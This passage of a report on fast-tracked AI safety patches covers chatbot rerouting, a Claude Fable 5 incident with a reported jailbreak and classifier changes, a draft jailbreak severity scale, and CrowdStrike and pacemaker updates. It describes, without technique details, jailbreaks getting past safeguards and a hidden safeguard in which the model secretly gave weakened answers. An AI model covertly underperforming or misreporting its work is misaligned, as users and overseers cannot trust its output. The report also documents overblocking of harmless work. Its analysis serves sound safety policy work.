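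Sheng and Lu's tests of freely downloadable models are easier to repeat, because anyone can keep the old weights and run them again. But Sheng and Lu couldn't say which part of an update had caused a particular regression.

### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would start sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models within the next month. Before the end of September, GPT-4o users were complaining that some of their answers were different. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch models partway through a chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system chose a model separately for each message, and ChatGPT would identify the current model if the user asked.

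This routing works like a fallback, except that OpenAI sent the message to a model it considered better suited to the subject. A mistaken switch could still be unwelcome, for example if someone was writing a novel with GPT-4o and a different model began writing when they reached a funeral scene.

On 3 October, OpenAI also updated the default model to help it recognise and support people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, estimated from live traffic that responses falling short of the company's standards had become 65% to 80% less common. It also reported results from two other kinds of test.

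| Subject | Fall in unsatisfactory responses, live traffic | Responses failing an automated test of hard conversations, before and after | Fall in unsatisfactory responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

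All of these results show improvement. The improvements were smaller in the clinicians' evaluations than in the other tests, but the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians agreed with one another about which responses were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the tests and published the results, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements on live traffic. It also didn't publish the starting rate for that traffic, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% of sensitive conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%.

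Such conversations are also hard to count. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a detector finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It would flag 9,999 harmless messages, so about 99% of its flags would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that small differences in method can greatly change its figures. The same arithmetic applies to a system that reroutes messages, but the October results don't include how often ChatGPT rerouted a message that needed no special care.

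The results also can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing and how much from the retraining. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI measured the improvement in live traffic while it was introducing both the new model and other safeguards. OpenAI did look for side effects in a later update, which gave ChatGPT "safety summaries" to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests, it found that everyday responses were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them.

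In October, OpenAI listed the rerouting among its improvements. The company didn't consider it a mistake, so nobody can say how long OpenAI took to correct it.

### Programmers moved to an older model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), this model for writing software was the first the company released with the precautions it reserves for a "High" ability to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safety classifiers that look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. These safeguards weren't strictly a safety patch, because they were part of a new model's release, but a developer could add the same kind of rerouting to an existing model in a hurry, and it would probably go wrong in similar ways.

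A week after the release, a paying customer was working with GPT-5.3-Codex when it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The customer turned on the program's logs, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The log is strong evidence that OpenAI rerouted one customer on 12 February, but it doesn't show how many others were affected, or whether the classifier had misjudged the customer's code or some other fault had flagged the wrong account.

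OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and admitted that they might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In its account, OpenAI didn't report how many customers were wrongly rerouted or how long the problem lasted. The safeguard was already active when OpenAI wrote the account, but only an early test version of the command-line program told users about the switch. The company promised notices everywhere else within days.

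A false positive could also affect far more than one of a customer's answers, because OpenAI was running many of its checks on whole accounts. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. If a programmer sends 200 harmless requests a day and one looks suspicious, checking requests would send only that one to the weaker model, while checking the account could send all the rest there too. Affected customers could regain the better model by proving their identity, but this may not have fully solved the problem, since a later commenter in the Hacker News thread complained that the rerouting had returned for a verified user.

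Customers were still reporting false positives in April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, cites complaints from someone tidying up their own program's interface and from an entrant in a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff told one customer that the report would help them adjust the classifier. The complaints show that the problem persisted after two months, but not whether it had become rarer, because people who get a correct answer from the right model have no reason to file a report.

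Account checks can also mislead testers who repeat Chen and colleagues' method. Suppose a tester asks GPT-5.3-Codex 100 questions about hacking and then 1,000 about prime numbers. If the hacking questions get the account flagged, GPT-5.2 will answer the prime number questions, and the tester may wrongly report that GPT-5.3-Codex has become worse at arithmetic. Testers can reduce this risk by using separate accounts for dangerous and ordinary questions and by recording which model gave each answer. Flagging may be easier to notice through the API. According to a notice quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, flagged API requests will produce an error message.

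### Finding the cause

Asking a chatbot the same questions on two dates can show that its behaviour changed, and by how much, but rarely why. If a chatbot stops answering questions about bleach, the developer may have retrained the model, tightened a classifier or added a line to the system prompt, and the user would see much the same refusal in each case. Outsiders can occasionally find the change itself, as users did in Grok's public system prompt.

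Users sometimes notice a decline that didn't start with an update. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI investigated the performance of Codex, its programming tool, and found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the program replaces a long conversation with a summary so that work can continue. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Outsiders sending Codex a fixed list of short questions would have missed this, because short conversations don't need compaction. OpenAI could find it because it had records of how people's sessions were changing.

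Developers can also test one change at a time, as Anthropic promised to do with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt, but an outsider who sees only the finished update can't. The developer's reasons are even harder to work out from the model's answers alone. For example, GPT-4's refusal to give opinions in June 2023 could have been a safety measure, an attempt to avoid political controversy or an accident of training.

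A developer using a fast track could make outside checks much more informative by publishing the date and purpose of each patch and the component it changed. It could also keep the previous version available for comparison, as OpenAI did with its dated copies of GPT-4. But the version before a safety patch still has the flaw, so the developer would have to restrict it to trusted testers.

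## An incident report: Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic published dates and reasons for most of the changes it made to Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026, so outsiders can see how long the company took to tighten one classifier after a reported jailbreak and to loosen others that blocked too much. Most of the figures come from Anthropic itself.

### A launch with broad classifiers

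Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Companies using the API had to set up this fallback themselves, and without it a flagged request failed.

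Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. It wrote that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 adds that staff put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision after the launch. As a result, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

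The company launched the new model with safeguards that it knew blocked some harmless requests, and promised to correct this later. Fast-tracking a safety patch involves a similar trade-off.

### A hidden safeguard lasts two days

Another classifier flagged requests for help with work on the most advanced AI systems, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the practice to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers found the paragraph describing it in the 319-page system card within hours, and many were furious.

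The next day, the company apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A changelog entry dated June 11 records the new behaviour, an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also says the company made the correction within 48 hours.

Hiding the safeguard would have made its mistakes very hard to find. A researcher whose harmless question set it off would have received a poor answer and probably blamed the model. With a visible fallback, the researcher would know that the question had been flagged and could complain. Anthropic kept restricting this kind of work, and its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as staff adapted the classifiers to new threats.

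### 120 academic questions

Anthropic's early data showed the classifiers triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026), a computer security news site, points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so mistaken blocks must have occurred in a smaller share of sessions. But the figure covers all sessions, including those of many people who never ask about biology.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test from launch week, gives a better idea of what students and doctors saw. The test used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 through the same software, so neither the software nor the wording of the prompts can explain the blocks.

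| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another was about how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, a chemical that muscles use for energy, after very hard exercise.

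The 36% figure depends heavily on the choice of subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of 60 questions (72%) in four subjects and none in the other four. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. Anthropic had meant to divert most biology and chemistry questions, so the test measured that policy as much as a malfunction.

For these users, the blocks were worse than a switch to a weaker model. The test ran in Claude Code, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. When several AI agents shared a job, one such error could stop all of it.

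Mowshowitz defended the broad classifiers by arguing that the practical alternative was no Fable 5 at all. Someone who disliked being sent to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases could keep using Opus 4.8 all the time. This argument is good when applied to a new product but weaker when applied to a patch for a model people already use, because they lose answers they were getting the day before.

### The export control order

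On Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work.

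The government evidently took a more serious view. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". Officials said the jailbreak report came from a highly credible partner, while Anthropic said it had seen only "verbal evidence". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

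No one had used export controls to restrict an AI model before, and the two sides hadn't agreed on how dangerous the jailbreak was. CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested on June 26, two weeks into the suspension.

### The retrained classifier

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information the model gives in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had begun to return a few days earlier, to more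 than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. The launch-week test doesn't provide that number either, because it took place before the retraining and included no debugging tasks. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how many harmless requests the patch blocked for each harmful answer it prevented.

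The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, a retrained classifier was much better at stopping familiar attacks than altered ones, and Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the Amazon technique. CAISI's reported verdict covers the strength of the safeguards more generally, but it is secondhand, includes no numbers, and doesn't address false positives.

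This was the third option in the rough rule for deciding, withdrawing the model while staff review the fix. Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 during the suspension, so taking longer over the fix didn't leave users exposed. A government body tested the new classifier before service resumed, so this wasn't an unreviewed fast track. Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, although they could still use Opus 4.8.

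Whether that was justified depends on how much harm the flaw was doing. Withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody if other models really could do everything in the Amazon report, but 19 days may have been reasonable if officials had good reason to fear that the jailbreak went further. The two sides lacked the shared estimate of the harm that they needed before choosing a response.

### The safety margin

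Anthropic attributes much of its classifiers' overblocking to what it calls a safety margin. Because no classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, staff deliberately set the classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, which blocks some that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin works like a lower classifier threshold. It also catches harmful requests that a jailbreak has disguised well enough to look almost harmless.

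In a later post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses** help attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware is an example.
- **High-risk dual uses** are normal work for security professionals but dangerous in other hands, such as breaking into a system to test its defences.
- **Low-risk dual uses** lean towards defence, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
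- **Benign uses** include debugging and fixing known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two groups. The margin includes a large share of the low-risk group. Any benign requests the classifiers block are probably false positives.

Because the margin blocks some harmless requests, someone can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. For example, a household chemistry classifier with a wide margin might block every question that names two cleaning products. A jailbreak that gets an answer to "Which of these should I never mix?" would bypass that classifier without causing harm. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far, including Amazon's, were minor in this way.

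If the company was right, the new classifier made Fable 5 worse for programmers and prevented little harm, because people could get the same help from other models. The patch could still have been worthwhile if attackers might have developed the technique into something more serious. But Anthropic also needed the government to lift its order, which gave the company a strong reason to block the reported behaviour however dangerous it was. A developer under that pressure may accept many more false positives than the risk justifies.

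### Loosening the classifiers

On August 7, Anthropic replaced its biology classifier with a more precise one. In the company's own tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

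Some fallbacks are correct, so an 85% fall in fallbacks isn't the same as an 85% fall in false positives. Suppose the old classifier flagged 990 harmless biology requests and 10 dangerous ones, and the new one flags 150 of the same 1,000. Fallbacks have fallen by 85% whether those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests or only 6. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no figure for the harmful requests the classifier missed.

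Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, the company claimed 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards. It attributed part of the drop to a policy change that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 specifies that the change applies to source code. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a method that attackers use more often.

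The 60% therefore reflects both a more accurate classifier and looser rules. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and two months after the patched model returned, Anthropic let everyone use its successor to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If the researchers were working from source code, the new rules permit much of what the June patch was built to block.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 should produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 did "at launch", before the June retraining. This suggests the company has more than offset the false positives added by the retraining, but how many it added remains unknown. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

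Anthropic published more about missed harmful requests this time than it had for the biology classifier. The cybersecurity classifiers reached the ceiling on a company test of what share of harmful examples they flagged. In another company test, Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The attacker could send up to 400 requests and try a new approach whenever the safeguards blocked it.

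Outside testers found few weaknesses. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic's review found that four had produced a working exploit, each with critical help from a second, weaker model. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 200 sensitive queries.

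These results are fairly good evidence that the looser cybersecurity safeguards didn't create a large weakness, although Anthropic reported all of them and had hired two of the three testers. The UK AI Security Institute would have been a more independent check, but ITPro carried a report that Anthropic had for the first time withheld a model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release.

### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

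| Change | Starting point | Reached users | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard made visible | Launch, June 9 | June 11 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity classifier tightened | Export control order, June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Biology classifier loosened | Launch, June 9 | August 7 | 59 |
| Cybersecurity safeguards loosened | Return of Fable 5, July 1 | September 1 | 62 |

Loosening took about three times as long as tightening, but the comparison is rough. The 19 days include talks with the government, and the new classifier may have been ready well before the order was lifted. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that adjusting a classifier would often take 1 to 10 days. The looser cybersecurity safeguards came with a new model, and waiting for its release may have delayed them.

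Loosening a classifier takes longer than tightening one, for good technical reasons. Staff can show that a tighter classifier works against a reported jailbreak by running that jailbreak many times and counting the failures, but showing that a looser one is safe requires them to check requests across a whole field, including ones that attackers have disguised. The several weeks of work on the biology classifier included such checks.

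The company's incentives probably pushed in the same direction. Anthropic had just lost its newest model for almost three weeks because of one missed attack, while mistakenly blocking a debugging request usually leads only to a complaint. A single case can't show how much of the delay came from caution about blame and how much from the difficulty of the work.

For a fast track, the slow loosening of the classifier matters more than the quick tightening, because the rough rule counts the days until someone finds and reverses a defect. Finding this defect took no time, since Anthropic announced the false positives itself. Reducing them took about two months, far longer than the 5 or 15 days in the invented examples. Staff could have restored the old classifier much sooner, but that would have reopened the flaw.

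A promise to review a patch after release would therefore not be enough. A developer could finish the review on time, confirm that the patch blocks too many harmless requests, and still leave it in place for months while working on a better one. A fast track would also need a deadline for correcting the patch, or a limit on how many harmless requests the patch could block in the meantime.

### Grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4

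After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to decide how seriously to treat a jailbreak. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The score depends on four axes:

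- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores on the four axes to get an initial level. The assessor can't lower that level but can raise it if they think the sum underestimates the danger, for example because a fix will take a long time or the jailbreak is worse in combination with another one.

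Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, and nothing else could have, the capability gain would have been large. A model that finds it today gives an attacker no new capability, because every scanner can detect it.

By the same logic, the Amazon jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably have been CJS-0, the lowest grade on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic says other models could do everything in the report, which would make the capability gain zero. Such a low grade could mean the government overreacted, or that a developer's estimate of capability gain shouldn't decide how serious a jailbreak is.

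The rule against lowering a score stops a developer from arguing down the level of an embarrassing report afterwards, but it doesn't help if the developer underestimates capability gain at the start. In a fast track, a hurried assessor might also score a minor jailbreak too high. Nobody could then use discretion to lower the level, and the developer might rush out a patch that blocked a lot of harmless work.

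For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. Deploying mitigations this early is the closest thing to a fast track in the episode. Limiting it to the worst cases makes sense because even a crude patch is likely to do less harm than an attack on a power grid.

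A severity score rates the flaw but not the patch. Anthropic's proposal doesn't specify how much testing a preliminary mitigation needs, how many harmless requests it may block, or when something better must replace it. In late November 2026, the company still called the severity scale an early draft.

### Who grades the report and sets the deadline

CNAS proposed that the government do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other developers' models. They would judge the attack's severity and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

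Three of CNAS's four axes are close to Anthropic's. Universality corresponds roughly to breadth, diffusion to discoverability, and "unlocks" to capability gain. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the information is and whether people can already get it elsewhere. The fourth axis, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that works through a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The government's response would depend on the severity, ranging from a patch, through broader corrections and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

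Such a process would have helped in June. Testing the Amazon technique on other models was the obvious way to find out whether Fable 5 had given attackers anything new, but Anthropic didn't publish its own results until the day the government lifted the order. A standing team might have answered this before anyone suspended the model. By testing variants, the team would also have shown whether the new classifier stopped more than the one technique in the report.

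Under the proposal, a government team could be slow, and officials who would be blamed for an attack might prefer too much blocking to too little. CNAS recognises that developers often overcorrect and catch harmless requests, but its recommendations don't include counting them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object to how much control developers have over jailbreak reports. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set the timetable for fixes themselves, and don't guarantee to act. They also have reason to underrate the jailbreaks reported to them, since admitting to a serious one damages their reputation.

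Some reports get no real response. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply, even though he included evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find jailbreaks that could help with biological or chemical weapons, but participants must sign agreements that stop them from discussing their findings without permission, even after a fix.

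The Fable 5 incident led to one improvement, a new Anthropic channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing such an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to pressure from the government, and note that the company's channel for reporting biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks remains closed.

They support the CJS scale but want someone other than the developer to apply it. In the short term, developers would publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, a third-party clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer, and keep the details private for a limited time while staff worked on a fix. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in computer security since 1988.

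The clearinghouse would also publish statistics for each model, including how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Developers would then find it much harder to ignore a report for months, and people would no longer have to guess how long the delay was. But a ranking by time to fix alone would reward developers for rushing. Anthropic could have looked faster in June by releasing a cruder classifier sooner, and the statistics would not have counted the programmers whose harmless requests it blocked. For readers to judge a patch, the clearinghouse would also need to publish how many harmless requests each fix blocked and for how long.

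## Incident reports from security software and medical devices

Companies that make security software and medical devices have already had to decide how much to test a protective update and how quickly to send it out. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. In 2017, Abbott released an update for pacemakers, and doctors installed it one patient at a time.

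### CrowdStrike's two update routes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Customers install a program called a sensor on each machine. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block attacks that an ordinary program would miss. An error there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor gradually, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It ran automated and manual tests, used the new version internally, gave it to early adopters and then released it to everyone. Customers could still choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also put each Windows version through Microsoft's certification tests.

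CrowdStrike released Rapid Response Content through a much faster process. The sensor uses this data to detect suspicious behaviour, so CrowdStrike can respond to new threats without changing the sensor's code. The sensor contains blank templates, which staff fill in with patterns to match. Staff stress-tested each template when it was new. A program called the Content Validator then checked each filled-in template, and CrowdStrike sent it out without a staged rollout. The option to stay a version behind applied only to the sensor's code.

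CrowdStrike stressed that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and contains no code. That may be why it got lighter checks, but a program in the kernel can crash a machine by misreading data. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by treating a line added to the system prompt as a minor setting because the model's weights stay the same.

### Twenty values for 21 fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template the company added in February 2024. The template helped detect attacks that use named pipes, a way for Windows programs to exchange data. It had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

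The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, an entry that matches anything, because the sensor then didn't need the missing value. The automated tests during development all used a wildcard there, and the four filled-in templates that CrowdStrike released in March and April did too, so they worked as expected.

On July 19, the company released two more, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The crash then happened in five steps:

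1. The Content Validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the new file.
2. CrowdStrike began sending the file to customers at 04:09 UTC.
3. The next time Windows notified a sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to compare the 21st value with the pattern.
4. Since there were only 20 values, the sensor read past the end of the list and treated what it found there as a memory address.
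5. The address was invalid, the sensor had no check to prevent the error, and Windows crashed.

The validator couldn't catch the mistake because it relied on the same wrong number as the template. Loading the file on a few real machines would probably have caught it. The Stack, a technology news site, similarly criticized CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing updates on the kinds of machines its customers used.

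CrowdStrike says it trusted the new file partly because the earlier ones had worked. But none of them had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. Similarly, a developer that has retrained a classifier on English jailbreaks four times without trouble still knows little about how a fifth version, trained on Hindi jailbreaks, will treat harmless questions in Hindi.

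The update also doesn't seem to have been urgent. CrowdStrike describes it as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. If a company has a fast way to release updates, staff may come to use it for ones that could easily wait a few hours.

### Why withdrawing the file wasn't enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Machines that first connected after that were safe. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news article about the outage. The outage caused major disruption at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

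Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that already had it. The sensor saves these files to disk, and its kernel driver loads early when Windows starts. Many machines therefore got stuck in a loop, restarting, reading the faulty file again and crashing before they could download a replacement.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the pre-update level by July 24 and about 99% by July 29. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so customers had probably repaired a smaller share of the crashed machines by each date.

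For software on customers' own machines, the rough rule has to include the time it takes to get those machines working again. CrowdStrike reversed its update in just over an hour, but some customers were still repairing computers days later.

### The remedies

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, added a check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and planned further checks in the validator. It also began testing every field with a specific pattern, and testing each filled-in template instead of only the first. The company hired two outside security firms to review its code and began a separate review of its development process.

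CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content in stages, which was the most important change for a fast track. After each stage, it waits and collects data on how the file affects machines before it continues or rolls the file back. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists this change as complete by August 6, less than three weeks after the outage.

Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates, and can subscribe to notes describing them. A hospital could try an update on office computers before installing it on machines that nurses use to look up patients' medicines. A customer that waits too long will miss protection against new attacks, but it can weigh that risk against the harm a crash would cause.

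A short staged rollout could have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company withdrew the file within 78 minutes, so waiting two hours before sending it to the rest would probably have been enough.

In the invented example for the rough rule, the patch prevented 9 units of harm a day, so delaying it by two hours would allow at most 0.75 units. A possible defect had an expected harm of 10 units a day. The short wait is clearly worthwhile if the defect would show up within two hours.

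### An update for 465,000 pacemakers

Doctors communicate with Abbott's pacemakers by radio, and a flaw could let an attacker get past the check on who was sending commands. The attacker could then change the pacemaker's settings or drain its battery, but would need to be nearby and highly skilled, according to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Researchers had demonstrated an attack publicly but hadn't released the code for it.

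The flaw affected 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, according to the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017). SC Magazine cites a BBC figure of 745,000 worldwide. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker.

Abbott responded with new firmware, the software built into the pacemaker. The FDA approved it on August 23, 2017, six days before it became available. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute.

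The FDA listed how often the process might go wrong, based on earlier firmware updates. The last column below applies those rates to all 465,000 US devices.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker reloads its old firmware after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

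Fourteen complete failures would be a tiny share of the total, but a patient who depends on the pacemaker for every heartbeat could die if it failed. The FDA therefore advised doctors to discuss the update with each patient at the next regular visit and to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was, and what the patient wanted. For patients who depended on constant pacing, the FDA suggested doing the update somewhere with temporary pacing and a replacement device at hand. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

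Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported that doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide over two years. Complications followed about 130 of the updates (0.032%). Most were discomfort or brief symptoms such as dizziness, but about 16 patients needed further surgery. These are the company's own figures, and doctors may not have reported every minor problem.

For defibrillator patients, the further surgery was due to an existing hardware fault that could leave a device stuck in backup mode after an update. Abbott prepared new software to detect the fault beforehand, so patients who hadn't yet had the update could avoid the problem. If every defibrillator had been updated on the same day, the fault would have been discovered too late to help anyone.

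The slow rollout also left many devices with the security flaw. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a separate study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. By September 2019, about 25% of Abbott's active pacemakers and defibrillators had received it. Some of the others were new devices that already had the improved software, but Abbott didn't say how many.

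### The FDA's policy on routine patches

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) says that the agency will "typically" not need to review routine security updates and patches before their release. A patch is routine only if it strengthens security in general or fixes a flaw with a "controlled" risk, meaning that the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low.

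The same patch can be routine on one device and not on another. One of the FDA's examples is an open communication port, a channel that other machines can use to connect to the device. Closing the port is routine if another feature stops attackers from installing their own firmware through it, because the risk is then controlled. If nothing stops them and they could interfere with the device's essential functions, the risk is uncontrolled and the patch is not routine.

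Manufacturers must normally report fixes for uncontrolled risks to the FDA. The agency doesn't intend to enforce this if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

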